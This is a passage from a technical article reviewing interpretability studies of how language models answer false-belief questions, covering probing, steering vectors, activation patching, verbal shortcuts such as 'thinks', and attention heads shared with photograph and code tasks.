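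### Whether a belief exists before the question

Both accounts suggest that models work out at least some beliefs only when asked about them. In the story about Bob and Carla, the word "coffee" comes before the sentence about whether Bob can observe Carla. Attention heads can read only earlier text, so the activations at "coffee" can't record whether Bob knows what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues found the result of the visibility lookback at the question and answer tokens.

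Steele and colleagues also used stories about two objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. When the story mentioned one object again, a probe decoded that object's colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other object's. This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. They take this as evidence that the model re-reads an object's colour when it needs it.

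If the same is true of Noor's belief, the model may have no record of it before the question is asked, so a wrong answer wouldn't contradict one. A model that answers "almond milk" may have kept only the separate pieces of information (the oat milk, the almond milk and the fact that Noor didn't see the change) and combined them wrongly when asked, rather than failing to report a belief it had already worked out. Neither study tested this inference on wrong answers.

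One could test this by probing for Noor's belief at the end of the story, before any question, and again at the last token before the answer. Zhu and colleagues recorded activations only after the belief statement, so their results can't settle the matter. Stories that state the belief outright are also different, because the model can re-read the belief in the text.

### Three points at which an answer can go wrong

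Together, the two accounts suggest three points at which a model could go wrong on a false-belief item. It could fail to derive the belief, select reality instead of the belief, or retrieve the wrong word. The table shows the results expected from each failure when the model answers "almond milk" about Noor. These expected results are also inferences, because both studies mainly explain how models succeed.

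| Point of failure | Expected probe results | Expected patching results |
|---|---|---|
| **Deriving the belief:** the model doesn't work out that Noor still believes in oat milk | A probe for her belief fails at the question, even if another probe detects that she missed the change | Patching in a belief router doesn't help, but patching in the missing information about what she saw may |
| **Selecting the frame:** the model works out her belief but reports what the pitcher really holds | A probe for her belief succeeds, while a probe at the last token indicates that the model has selected reality | Patching in a belief router from an unrelated story changes the answer to "oat milk" |
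| **Fetching the word:** the model selects the right milk but retrieves the wrong name | A probe for the position of the selected milk succeeds in the middle layers, but a probe for the answer word fails in later ones | The middle-layer state, copied into another story, makes the model choose the option in the corresponding position |

The model tracks Noor's belief correctly but answers wrongly only in the second and third failures. In the first, it tracks what she saw but gets her belief wrong, both internally and in its answer. A probe that detects only whether she saw the change can't distinguish these cases.

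The patching experiment also has to target the right stage. Copying the last token's entire state from a correct run at a late enough layer would repair all three errors, because that state already contains the answer. The repair would not show which step had failed.

Behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B suggests that the first two steps can fail separately. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 87% of questions correctly when it had to derive a belief from what a character saw, regardless of the order of events. When a story stated both a belief and a conflicting reality, worked examples led the model to rely on the order of the sentences. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* concludes that the model can attribute a belief based on what someone saw but can't keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact.

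Questions about actions may add another point of failure. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions trained to change the colour the model reported did so every time, but never changed which person it chose. Other directions changed the chosen person every time and the reported colour in 32% of cases. The two were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the chosen person in 49% of cases.

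These stories involved no beliefs, but something similar could explain why models do better on SimpleToM at recognising that Mary doesn't know about the mouldy chips than at predicting that she will pay for them. A model might use one subspace to report what Mary knows and another to predict what she does. An intervention that corrected its answer about her knowledge could then leave its prediction about her behaviour unchanged.

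## When tracking is right and the answer is wrong

A model might track Noor's belief correctly and still answer "almond milk". Researchers can look for such cases by steering the model, which means changing its internal activations as it runs. If a small change turns wrong answers into right ones, the model may already have been able to attribute the beliefs. Two teams have corrected many wrong answers on BigToM this way, using models from 2023. But steering can also correct an answer without using any ability the model already had.

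### Steering Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B

Zhu and colleagues steered both models with the probes they had trained on them. In Mistral, they chose the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes. For each token of the answer, they changed the output $x$ of each chosen head to

$$x + \alpha\sigma\theta$$

where $\theta$ is a direction taken from the probe's weights, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

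The protagonist direction raises the probe's estimate that a statement is true for the character. The reversed oracle direction lowers its estimate that the statement is true in the story. The joint direction raises its estimate that the statement is true for the character and false in the story. Random directions served as a control. All scores come from 100 stories in two versions:

| Direction | Mistral: true-belief | Mistral: false-belief | Mistral: both-correct | DeepSeek: true-belief | DeepSeek: false-belief | DeepSeek: both-correct |
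|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Oracle, reversed | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Joint | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random directions made little difference, so disturbing these heads isn't enough to correct the answers. The protagonist direction also had almost no effect on Mistral, although it seems most closely related to what the character believes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about reality may override the character's belief. Mistral improved when they weakened the oracle signal, which fits this suggestion.

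The protagonist direction may also have failed for a simpler reason. Its probe learned to separate statements that are true for Noor from statements that are false for her, and across the two versions of the story, oat milk and almond milk appear equally often in each group. So there is no obvious reason why pushing along this direction would make the model more likely to answer with one milk than the other.

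The joint direction favours one of them. A statement that is true for the character but false in the story always describes the original state, and it always follows a story in which the character missed the change. Adding this direction could therefore push the model towards naming the original state, or towards treating every story as a false-belief story. Either effect would correct false-belief answers but make true-belief answers wrong.

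This happened in one of the stories that Zhu and colleagues print. Ravi, a farmer, sees a branch full of ripe mangoes, and then a monkey eats them. When Ravi doesn't see the monkey, Mistral wrongly answers that he believes there are no ripe mangoes, and steering corrects the answer. When Ravi does see the monkey, Mistral answers correctly without steering, but with steering it answers that he believes the branch has ripe mangoes. Mistral's answers match the current state of the branch in both versions without steering, and the original state in both with steering. Testing only the false-belief version would therefore make steering look successful.

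### How the pairs changed

Ravi's story turns out to be unusual for Mistral. The three scores for each model determine how many story pairs it got right in both versions, in one, or in neither:

| Version answered correctly | Mistral, unsteered | Mistral, joint direction | DeepSeek, unsteered | DeepSeek, joint direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |
| Only true-belief | 64% | 27% | 36% | 25% |
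| Only false-belief | 2% | 8% | 10% | 36% |
| Neither | 3% | 7% | 17% | 1% |

Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's false-belief answers and none of its true-belief answers. Its both-correct score rose by 27 points, so at least 27 of the 33 corrected answers must belong to pairs in which the true-belief answer was also right after steering. Steering can't have simply made Mistral favor the original state in every case, because that would have made the true-belief answers wrong.

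With steering, Mistral was also marked wrong on ten true-belief questions that it had previously got right. In three of these, including the one about Noor, it still gave the right letter, but in a form that the grader rejected. In the other seven, it chose the original state. Of the 33 repairs, 18 changed the answer to option a and 15 to option b, so Mistral did not simply come to prefer one letter.

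DeepSeek's false-belief score also rose by 27 points, but its both-correct score rose by only one point. Across the two versions, 59 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 56 of them moved from option b to option a. The correct option usually has the same letter in both versions of a story, so a growing preference for a would correct some pairs and spoil others. 48 of the changes also moved towards the original state, so DeepSeek may have acquired two biases, one towards option a and one towards the original state. Its higher false-belief score is therefore poor evidence that it could attribute the beliefs beforehand.

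The shared letters also make the both-correct score less reliable. A model that always picks the same letter gets both versions of a story right or both wrong, so it can score around 50% without reading the story. Reversing the oracle direction gave DeepSeek its highest both-correct score, 44%, but its true-belief accuracy fell and its false-belief accuracy barely changed. The share of pairs it got wrong in both versions also rose, from 17% to 33%. Greater reliance on the letter would explain both increases. Randomising the order of the options separately for each version would fix this problem with the score.

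Some of Mistral's repairs also corrected less than the scores suggest. Of the 33 original replies, 13 already gave the right belief next to the wrong letter, and three more included a statement that the character didn't know about the change. These 16 replies showed signs of competence without any intervention.

The steered replies aren't always better explained, either. In one story, a potter called Rohan selects some soft clay, which dries out while he is at lunch without him noticing. Before steering, Mistral chose the wrong letter but wrote that Rohan believes the clay is soft. After steering, it named the same belief but added "(before the incident), but later", although nothing in the story changes his mind. Three other repaired replies also refer to an earlier point in the story. Steering may therefore have led Mistral to answer partly about the situation at the start of the story,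 which gives the right answer on every false-belief item.

### Contrastive steering in Llama-2 and Pythia

Bortoletto and colleagues used a method called *contrastive activation addition*, which needs no probes. For each training story $p$, they ran the model with a positive completion $c^+$, such as the correct belief, and a negative completion $c^-$. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference between the two residual streams across the set of stories $D$:

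$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[h_\ell(p,c^+) - h_\ell(p,c^-)\big]$$

They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it at every token after the prompt. On the test stories that Zhu and colleagues used, this improved accuracy much more than the older probe-based steering did. In Llama-2-13B, for example, probe-based steering raised false-belief accuracy from 44% to 45%, while the contrastive vector raised it to 88%.

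The best results for the three scores don't always come from the same steered model, however. Bortoletto and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each score:

| Model | Unsteered: true-belief, false-belief, both-correct | Steered: true-belief, false-belief, both-correct | Layer used for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44%, 44%, 44% | 66%, 71%, 54% | 11, 31, 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52%, 44%, 35% | 85%, 88%, 66% | 12, 14, 12 |
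| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84%, 56%, 47% | 97%, 94%, 91% | 12, 12, 12 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90%, 87%, 78% | 99%, 97%, 95% | 16, 19, 18 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69%, 75%, 56% | 92%, 97%, 89% | 18, 25, 18 |
| Pythia-12B | 44%, 44%, 44% | 54%, 64%, 54% | 0, 9, 0 |

For Llama-2-13B, the true-belief score of 85% and the both-correct score of 66% come from the same steering setting. In the remaining 19% of pairs where the model got the true-belief version right, it got the false-belief version wrong, so its false-belief accuracy was at most 81%. The published false-belief score of 88% comes from steering at a different layer, so no single steered version of the model achieved all three scores.

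Researchers also inflate scores if they use the test stories to choose the best of many settings. A 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model has 40 layers, and the published results use three non-zero strengths, which gives 120 combinations. With about 100 test stories, luck could add several points to the best combination's score, but it couldn't raise the score from 44% to 88%.

Llama-2-13B-chat provides the best evidence because all three of its scores came from the same layer and strength. Its both-correct score rose from 47% to 91%, far above what a model could get by always choosing the same letter or always favoring one state.

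The smallest gains probably have nothing to do with belief. Four of the 12 models, including Llama-2-7B and Pythia-12B, scored exactly 44% on all three measures before steering. A model that always chose the same letter would produce this pattern. If it switched to the other letter, it would score about 56%, which is close to the both-correct scores of 54% or 55% that these four models reached after steering. In three of them, the best both-correct score came from steering the first layer, where the model has done little processing of the story.

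#### A vector that also works on other tasks

Bortoletto and colleagues applied the vectors from the belief task to two other BigToM tasks. In one, the model has to predict what the character will do. In the other, it is told what the character did, but not whether she saw the change, and has to infer what she believes. For instance, if Noor goes back to the fridge for oat milk, she must know about the swap.

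Llama-2-13B-chat's both-correct score on this second task rose from 31% to 87%. A rule about the words "sees" and "does not see" can't explain the improvement, because the stories no longer contain that information. The model's both-correct score on questions about actions rose less, from 38% to 54%. The researchers reused the vector from the first task but again chose the layer and strength separately for each task and score.

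They compared the contrastive vectors with no steering and with the probe-based method, but not with random vectors of the same size. They also report that steering improved every model's score on BigToM's control stories, such as the one with the musician. However, the control scores are identical to the true-belief scores for all 12 models, with and without steering. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the control table may repeat the true-belief results.

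### Explanations of a repaired answer

**The belief was present but outweighed.** On this account, the model tracked Noor's belief that the milk was oat milk, but stronger information about the real contents determined its answer. Weakening that information should correct the false-belief answer and do little harm on the true-belief item, where Noor correctly believes the milk is almond milk. Mistral's results fit this prediction fairly well, since only seven of its 95 correct true-belief answers changed to the original state. DeepSeek's results fit less well because 16 of its 73 correct answers became wrong.

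**Steering shifted a general bias.** Suppose steering adds the same amount $c$ to the log-odds of the original state in every story. Write $d_{\text{seen}}$ and $d_{\text{unseen}}$ for the unsteered log-odds when the character does and doesn't see the change. The steered model gets both versions right if

$$d_{\text{seen}} + c < 0 < d_{\text{unseen}} + c$$

With log-odds of −5 and −1, the unsteered model gives the current state as its answer both times. Adding 3 changes these to −2 and 2, which makes both answers correct. This works only because the model already favored the current state less strongly when the character missed the change. If the log-odds were the same in both versions, no constant shift could make both answers correct.

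A shifted bias is therefore compatible with competence. The model would be sensitive to what the character saw, but a strong bias toward reality would keep this from affecting its answers. It need not have worked out a belief and then suppressed it. Researchers could test this without steering by using the same labelled stories to fit a cut-off to the unsteered log-odds. If the cut-off raised the both-correct score as much as steering did, the output scores would already contain enough information to explain the repair.

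A fixed direction is the same for every story, so it can't contain Ravi's belief about the mangoes. It could still supply a general instruction, such as to prefer the earlier state whenever someone misses an event, or activate a computation that the model wouldn't otherwise use. The researcher uses labelled examples to find a direction that has this effect, so the labels contribute to the result. A reminder in a prompt could also supply such an instruction or activate such a computation.

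*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering vectors to distinguish between different causes of models' success and failure on false-belief tests.

Sahin and colleagues provide evidence about what a steering direction needs to contain. They steered 22 heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with average differences from three kinds of task. In the belief task, a character either sees or misses a change. In the photograph task, someone takes a picture before or after the change. In the Python task, a copy of a list keeps its old value after the original changes, while a second name for the same list doesn't.

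On belief questions, directions from the belief task moved the difference between the two answers' output scores by 20.9 towards the alternative answer, compared with random directions. Directions from the photograph task moved it by 23.2, and directions from code by 15.6. When the researchers assigned the same directions to the wrong heads, they moved it by at most about 1.

Labels on lines of code contain no information about minds, so a direction doesn't have to carry information about beliefs to change a belief answer. This makes it less likely that steering works by giving the model information about what characters believe. But correcting an answer by steering also doesn't show that the direction represents belief, because the same steering might work on any question about an outdated record.

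In another experiment, Sahin and colleagues took the average activation difference between false-belief and true-belief stories and added it to the residual stream in true-belief stories. The heads that retrieve the answer then attended more to the object's old location than to its current one, even though the character had seen it move. Ravi's answers changed in the same way. Adding such a direction can make a model answer as if a character held a false belief when the character knows the truth.

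### Tests for a repair

A repair should first beat random directions of the same size, and preferably also the shuffled directions that Sahin and colleagues used. These controls rule out an arbitrary disturbance, but they can't show which of the three explanations is right. Other tests give different results under each one:

| Test | Belief present but overruled | General bias shifted | Something supplied by the examples |
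|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the both-correct score with a cut-off on the unsteered log-odds | Steering can do better than the cut-off | The cut-off does about as well | Steering can do better than the cut-off |
| Check which wrong answers steering corrects | Mostly those on which a probe had found the right belief | Mostly those on which reality had only a small lead | Mostly those in stories like the training examples |
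| Apply the same direction, layer and strength to new tasks | The repair carries over | It carries over where the same preference gives the right answer | It carries over poorly |
| Patch in a state from the model's own correct run on another story | The model gives the answer that fits the failed story | Only near-ties change | Little changes, because the model lacks a usable state to copy |

The second test is whether steering corrects wrong answers more often when the probe was right about the same story. If steering corrected answers just as often when the probe was wrong, the corrections would be little evidence that the model had tracked the right belief but not used it. The published results don't allow this comparison, because Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral's probe and its answers on different stories.

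Zhu and colleagues tested transfer by applying the joint direction from the belief task to two other tasks. Mistral's both-correct score rose from 26% to 33% on questions about actions and from 16% to 22% when the model had to infer a belief from an action. DeepSeek's rose from 31% to 37% on the first task and fell from 29% to 28% on the second. With 100 stories, changes this small are weak evidence of transfer.

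On the ToMi benchmark, the transferred direction raised Mistral's false-belief score from 63.8% to 71.0%, but its score over all questions rose by only 1.9 points. Its score on the other questions must therefore have risen by less than 1.9 points or fallen. Steering did not harm Mistral's broad academic knowledge as measured by MMLU, where its score stayed at about 57.5%.

Patching is the most informative of these tests if researchers copy a state that only makes the model report a belief, so that the belief's content has to come from the story the model got wrong. A late state is unsuitable because it already contains the answer. The belief router in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* is the right kind of state, but the experiments tested it on questions that models normally complete with the real colour, not on false-belief questions that they had answered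 wrongly.

The repairs in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B-chat come closest to showing competence without performance. The Mistral repairs raised the both-correct score and did better than random directions, but they transferred only weakly. The Llama vector raised the score much further and worked on stories with different cues, but that experiment had no random control. Both models probably had usable information about what the characters knew and often failed to use it. To show that the models had also worked out the right belief before answering wrongly, researchers would need to use both probing and patching on the same failed items.

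## When the answer is right and tracking is missing

When Noor misses the swap, a model can answer "oat milk" without working out anything about her. It may have learned a rule that characters in such stories always look in the wrong place. If the model still answers "oat milk" when Noor sees the swap, its first answer probably had little to do with what she believes.

OpenAI's o1-preview showed this pattern when it answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of true-belief questions. Another sign is accuracy that drops when the story contains more than one possible answer. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a 3-billion-parameter model had to say what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. It was right 94% of the time when the story mentioned only one colour, which the model could copy, and 28% of the time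 when the story mentioned two.

### Stories in which the character can see

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief stories about as well as a nine-year-old. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believes it contains chocolate.

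The result depended on how the sentence continued. After "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn", the right answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure here too, but Ullman traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which led the model to prefer "chocolate".

Ullman argues that one such failure can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

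Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, turned Ullman's alterations into a larger test. In the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the original false-belief questions correctly. It got none right when the containers were transparent, so that the returning character could see the object, or when the object lay on top of a container instead of inside it. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two alterations. The categories are small, with 73 questions across all the stories about moved objects, but GPT-4 scored almost exactly as a model would by always naming the first location.

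The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from its owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest one way a model could acquire such a habit. People rarely write down the obvious, and a story in which everyone knows where the object is would be boring, so training text may favour surprising endings.

A failure on an altered story can also have a cause that comes before any reasoning about belief. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added one sentence or phrase at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers, to find out which missing step caused the errors:

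| Change to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None: the container is transparent | 20.4% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20.4% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40.4% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27.1% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 55.7% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 89.6% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. When the story said that the character recognised them, the model usually gave the right answer. That statement gives away much of the answer, since a character who recognises the popcorn can hardly believe it is chocolate. Still, a model that only matched the plot to a familiar one would have ignored it.

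Newer models handle most alterations of this kind. Ullman had worried that publishing the altered stories would let future models train on them, so de Haan and colleagues based the 14 new items described earlier on the same principles as his. With thinking on, Claude got most of them right. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still describes newer models as brittle under simple changes, but its examples of newer models are GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024.

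On a different set of stories, You and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 92.0% of questions about a single character's belief, but only 32.5% of questions about beliefs nested four deep. They also point out that a shortcut can still work on some deeply nested questions. In those questions, the most deeply nested belief comes from one of the earliest events in the story, so a model that names an early location may be right by accident.

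### What the word "thinks" does to the answer

Altered stories show that a model's success is fragile but not what it depended on. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, published in March 2026, identifies one influence on success, a verb in the question. The researchers tested 17 open-weight models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on the same stories that Trott and colleagues used.

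Each of the 12 scenarios has 16 versions, for a total of 192. In one scenario, Ed puts his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study. Ed either watches the move or misses it, and the last sentence is either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The versions also vary which location the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so a preference for either position can't produce a high score. The model's answer is the location to which it assigns the higher probability as the next word.

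Across the models, "thinks" helped on false-belief items and hurt on true-belief items, compared with "goes to get". Larger models did better on false-belief items and worse on true-belief items. The base versions of OLMo 2, at the end of the main stage of training, illustrate both effects:

| Item and wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
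| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |

The 13-billion-parameter model correctly answers 93.8% of false-belief items with "thinks". But when Ed watches Seana move the keys, it says 81% of the time that he thinks they are still in the hall, an error that testing only false-belief items would miss. It makes this mistake only about 10% of the time with "goes to get". With "thinks", the error is so frequent that the model's both-correct score can't exceed 18.8%.

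The table also contains evidence that the larger models use what Ed saw. There are only two possible answers, so the two accuracies for a given wording add up to 100% if the model names the hall equally often whether or not Ed watched. Any excess is how much more often it names the hall when he missed the move. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the excess is 44 percentage points with "goes to get" and 13 with "thinks". For the 32-billion-parameter model, it is 58 and 33 points. Besides shifting these models towards the hall, "thinks" therefore makes their answers depend less on what Ed saw.

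In the 7-billion-parameter model, the excess is 4 points with "goes to get" and 25 with "thinks". The model almost always names the real location when the prompt uses "goes to get", but sometimes takes Ed's absence into account when it uses "thinks". A shortcut that depended only on the verb would not produce the 25-point excess, because the verb is the same whether or not Ed watches.

Instruction tuning reduced the effect of the verb, while training for reasoning increased it. However, the researchers compared next-word probabilities, so the reasoning models could not write out any reasoning before answering. The result therefore applies only to these immediate predictions and does not show how the models would answer in normal use.

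#### The linguistic explanation

The paper's explanation starts with the difference between "think" and "know". A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store." If the speaker says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store", a listener may infer that Bo might not have gone. Choosing the weaker verb suggests that the stronger one wouldn't be appropriate, which linguists call an *anti-presupposition*.

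In training text, "thinks" would then often introduce something uncertain or false. A model could learn this association and apply it to Ed. The association would favor the false location, which is the right answer only if Ed missed the move.

The wording with "goes to get" may have its own bias. A person can only get keys from where the keys really are, so the sentence could favour the study for reasons unrelated to Ed's belief. The experiment compares only these two wordings, and the researchers recommend adding other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

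#### Steering with a "think" direction

To test whether this information affects the answer, the researchers steered OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They paired stories that differed only in the final wording and subtracted the activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks" at the last token. The average difference gave them a direction, which they called the *think vector*. For each scenario, they calculated it from the other 11, so that it couldn't contain the answer. They then added it to the activations or subtracted it, with the clearest effects in layers 10 to 12:

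| Item and wording | Adding the think vector | Subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | More accurate | Less accurate |
| False belief, "thinks" | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| True belief, "goes to get" | Less accurate | More accurate |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | More accurate |

Most of these results fit the explanation. Adding the vector to a story with "goes to get" has much the same effect as writing "thinks", and subtracting it from a story with "thinks" partly undoes the word's effect. The exception is the second row, where adding the vector lowered accuracy that was already near the maximum. The researchers suggest that the redundant information disrupted the model.

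They compared steering with no steering, but not with steering in random directions. Still, a random direction would be unlikely to improve accuracy in one row and reduce it in another, and even less likely to reverse both effects when subtracted. A more serious limitation is that the two wordings differ in other ways, such as "in the" versus "from the", so the vector may include some of these differences along with whatever "thinks" contributes.

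The researchers caution that the crossover "does not necessarily imply an absence of genuine ToM reasoning". In their view, the verb and the familiar plot can help or interfere with whatever reasoning the model does. The OLMo 2 scores support this, since the larger models' answers depend on what Ed saw as well as on the verb.

### People show the same bias

Trott and colleagues found the verb's effect in people too. They reanalysed answers from 613 people, who had each completed one of the stories, and compared them with answers from 41 models. People named the start location more often after "thinks", and the size of this effect put them at the 49th percentile of the models. The effect was stronger in the larger models, whereas *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* found it about equally strong at every size.

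What the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues also controlled for each model's log-odds, and what the character had seen still predicted people's answers in every case.

They suggest that a model could learn the association between "thinks" and falsehood from word statistics, because it is part of how the word is conventionally used. Working out what Ed believes may require tracking the situation in the story, which could be harder to learn from word statistics.

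A bias from the word "thinks" is therefore weak evidence that a model can't attribute beliefs, because people have the bias too and still answer about 83% of these questions correctly. The evidence is stronger when the bias determines the answer, as it usually does in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 when Ed watches the move.

Neither study used probes to check whether the models tracked the characters' beliefs internally, so their results can't show that tracking was missing on any particular item with a right answer. A failed probe wouldn't be enough either, since probes make errors. A stronger test would change only the information about what Ed saw, by patching in activations from the matching true-belief story. If the model kept its right false-belief answer after this change, but lost it when the researchers removed the think vector, the answer would depend on the verb rather than on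 what Ed saw.

### A mechanism shared with photographs and code

A right answer can also come from a process that responds to the right features of the story but isn't specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues found such a process in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in a November 2026 study.

In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Once she is out of sight, the truck moves to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, the question is where the truck appears in a picture taken before or after the move. In the Python version, an item in a list changes, and the question is about either a copy made before the change, which keeps the old item, or a second name for the same list, which shows the new one.

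In all three tasks, the model has to determine whether something still matches the current state or has *diverged* from it, and then give either the old value or the new one. The researchers looked for attention heads that perform each step by patching one head at a time at the last token.

#### Separating the two jobs

In an ordinary pair of stories, Alice misses the move in one and sees it in the other, so the right answer changes too. A head that affects the output could carry either the divergence or the answer. To distinguish between these, the researchers also used pairs in which the right answer stays the same. In one story, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In the other, she sees the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The right answer is Elm Avenue both times, but that is the truck's old location in the first story and its current location in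 the second.

Suppose the researchers copy a head's output from the first story into the second. If the head carries the answer, the model should still say Elm Avenue. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should switch to the old location in the second story, Juniper Lane. The score for a head is

$$s = \big(z^*_{\text{pred}} - z^*_{\text{right}}\big) - \big(z_{\text{pred}} - z_{\text{right}}\big)$$

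where $z_{\text{right}}$ is the model's output score for the right answer, $z_{\text{pred}}$ is its score for the answer that the patch should produce, and the asterisks mark the scores after patching. A positive value means that the patch moved the model in the predicted direction.

To find heads that carry the answer, the researchers used pairs of stories with the two locations swapped. Alice missed the move in both stories.

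The heads that respond to divergence are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetch the answer are in layers 36 to 46. Of the model's 1,920 heads, only five were in both groups in the belief task. When the divergence and the answer both changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed separately, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads. A second model, Gemma-2-27B, had the same order of layers and nearly the same correlation.

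The divergence heads were largely the same in all three tasks. Across the model's heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.90 with those for code.

#### How well the directions transfer

In the steering experiment described earlier, directions taken from photographs had 111% of the effect that belief directions had on belief questions, and directions taken from code had 75%. The researchers took only the direction from the photograph or code task and set its strength to match the activations in the belief stories.

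The transfer was weaker the other way. On photograph questions, directions from belief stories had 68% of the effect of directions from photographs, and directions from code had 23%. On code questions, directions from belief stories had 36% of the effect of directions from code, and directions from photographs had 39%. The tasks therefore share part of a mechanism, but the heads may also respond to other features of each task.

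These percentages describe changes in the output scores, which don't always change the answer. In the residual-stream experiment described earlier, adding the difference between false-belief and true-belief stories reduced accuracy on true-belief items from 92.9% to 64.4%, while adding a random direction reduced it to 85.8%. Subtracting the same difference from false-belief items reduced accuracy only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about as much as a random direction did. The model still has other information that favours the right answer.

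Position was also a possible confound. In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated location is always mentioned first, so a head that seems to detect divergence might only encode "first location". Sahin and colleagues checked this with the code task, where they could change positions independently. The heads' outputs matched the distinction between copies and shared lists much better than any measure of position. When the researchers kept the answer at the same position in both programs, patching the heads still had 89% to 99% of its usual effect.

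### How this differs from a verbal shortcut

None of the questions in these belief stories contains "thinks" or "believes". They ask, for example, where Alice would go to find the truck. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still answers more than 90% of both true-belief and false-belief questions correctly, so the shortcut based on "thinks" can't explain its success. Memorised stories about people looking in the wrong place are also unlikely to explain attention heads that have the same role in Python, although Sahin and colleagues don't rule out a very abstract template.

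Tests on a new story could separate the possible explanations. Suppose a model says that Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk after she misses the swap. Each explanation predicts different results when a researcher changes the story or the question:

| Change | The model relies on "thinks" | The model relies on a memorised plot | The model detects divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what Noor will say is in the pitcher | Success disappears | Still right | Still right |
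| Let Noor watch the swap, and keep "thinks" | Wrong | Wrong if the story still resembles the familiar plot | Right |
| Ask what a photograph taken before the swap shows | No help from the shortcut | No help from the plot | Right |

Real models can combine these strategies. Removing the word "thinks" lowered the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2's accuracy on false-belief items from 56% to 4%, so nearly all of its success depended on that word. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 98% to 83%.

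### Does a general mechanism count as competence?

A right answer that comes from the divergence heads is harder to interpret. One could argue that the model succeeds without being able to attribute beliefs, or that using these heads is how it attributes them.

The argument against competence relies on the photograph task, which psychologists use because it has the same structure as the belief task but involves no mind. Someone can solve it without understanding belief, so if a model solves both tasks with the same heads, its success on the belief task is weak evidence of any ability beyond what the photograph task requires. In people, the right temporoparietal junction generally responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Some researchers interpret this as evidence of dedicated machinery for reasoning about beliefs, but others dispute that interpretation.

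Beliefs also behave differently from photographs. A picture of Noor's pitcher taken before the swap will always show oat milk. Noor will change her mind if she looks into the pitcher, tastes the milk or hears about the swap from her coworker. A model that treated her belief as a fixed record would do well on the standard story and fail as soon as she learned something new. GPT-4's 0% on stories in which the returning character could see the object is what one would expect from such a model. (Nobody has looked for these heads in GPT-4, so this is only a resemblance.)

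The argument for competence is that complex abilities are usually built from simpler ones that have other uses. Someone who uses addition to multiply large numbers can still really multiply. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence, the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, doesn't require a part of the system dedicated to one ability. A process that works for trucks, hair colour and lists in Python is also much closer to the general algorithm Ullman asked for than a set of memorised answers.

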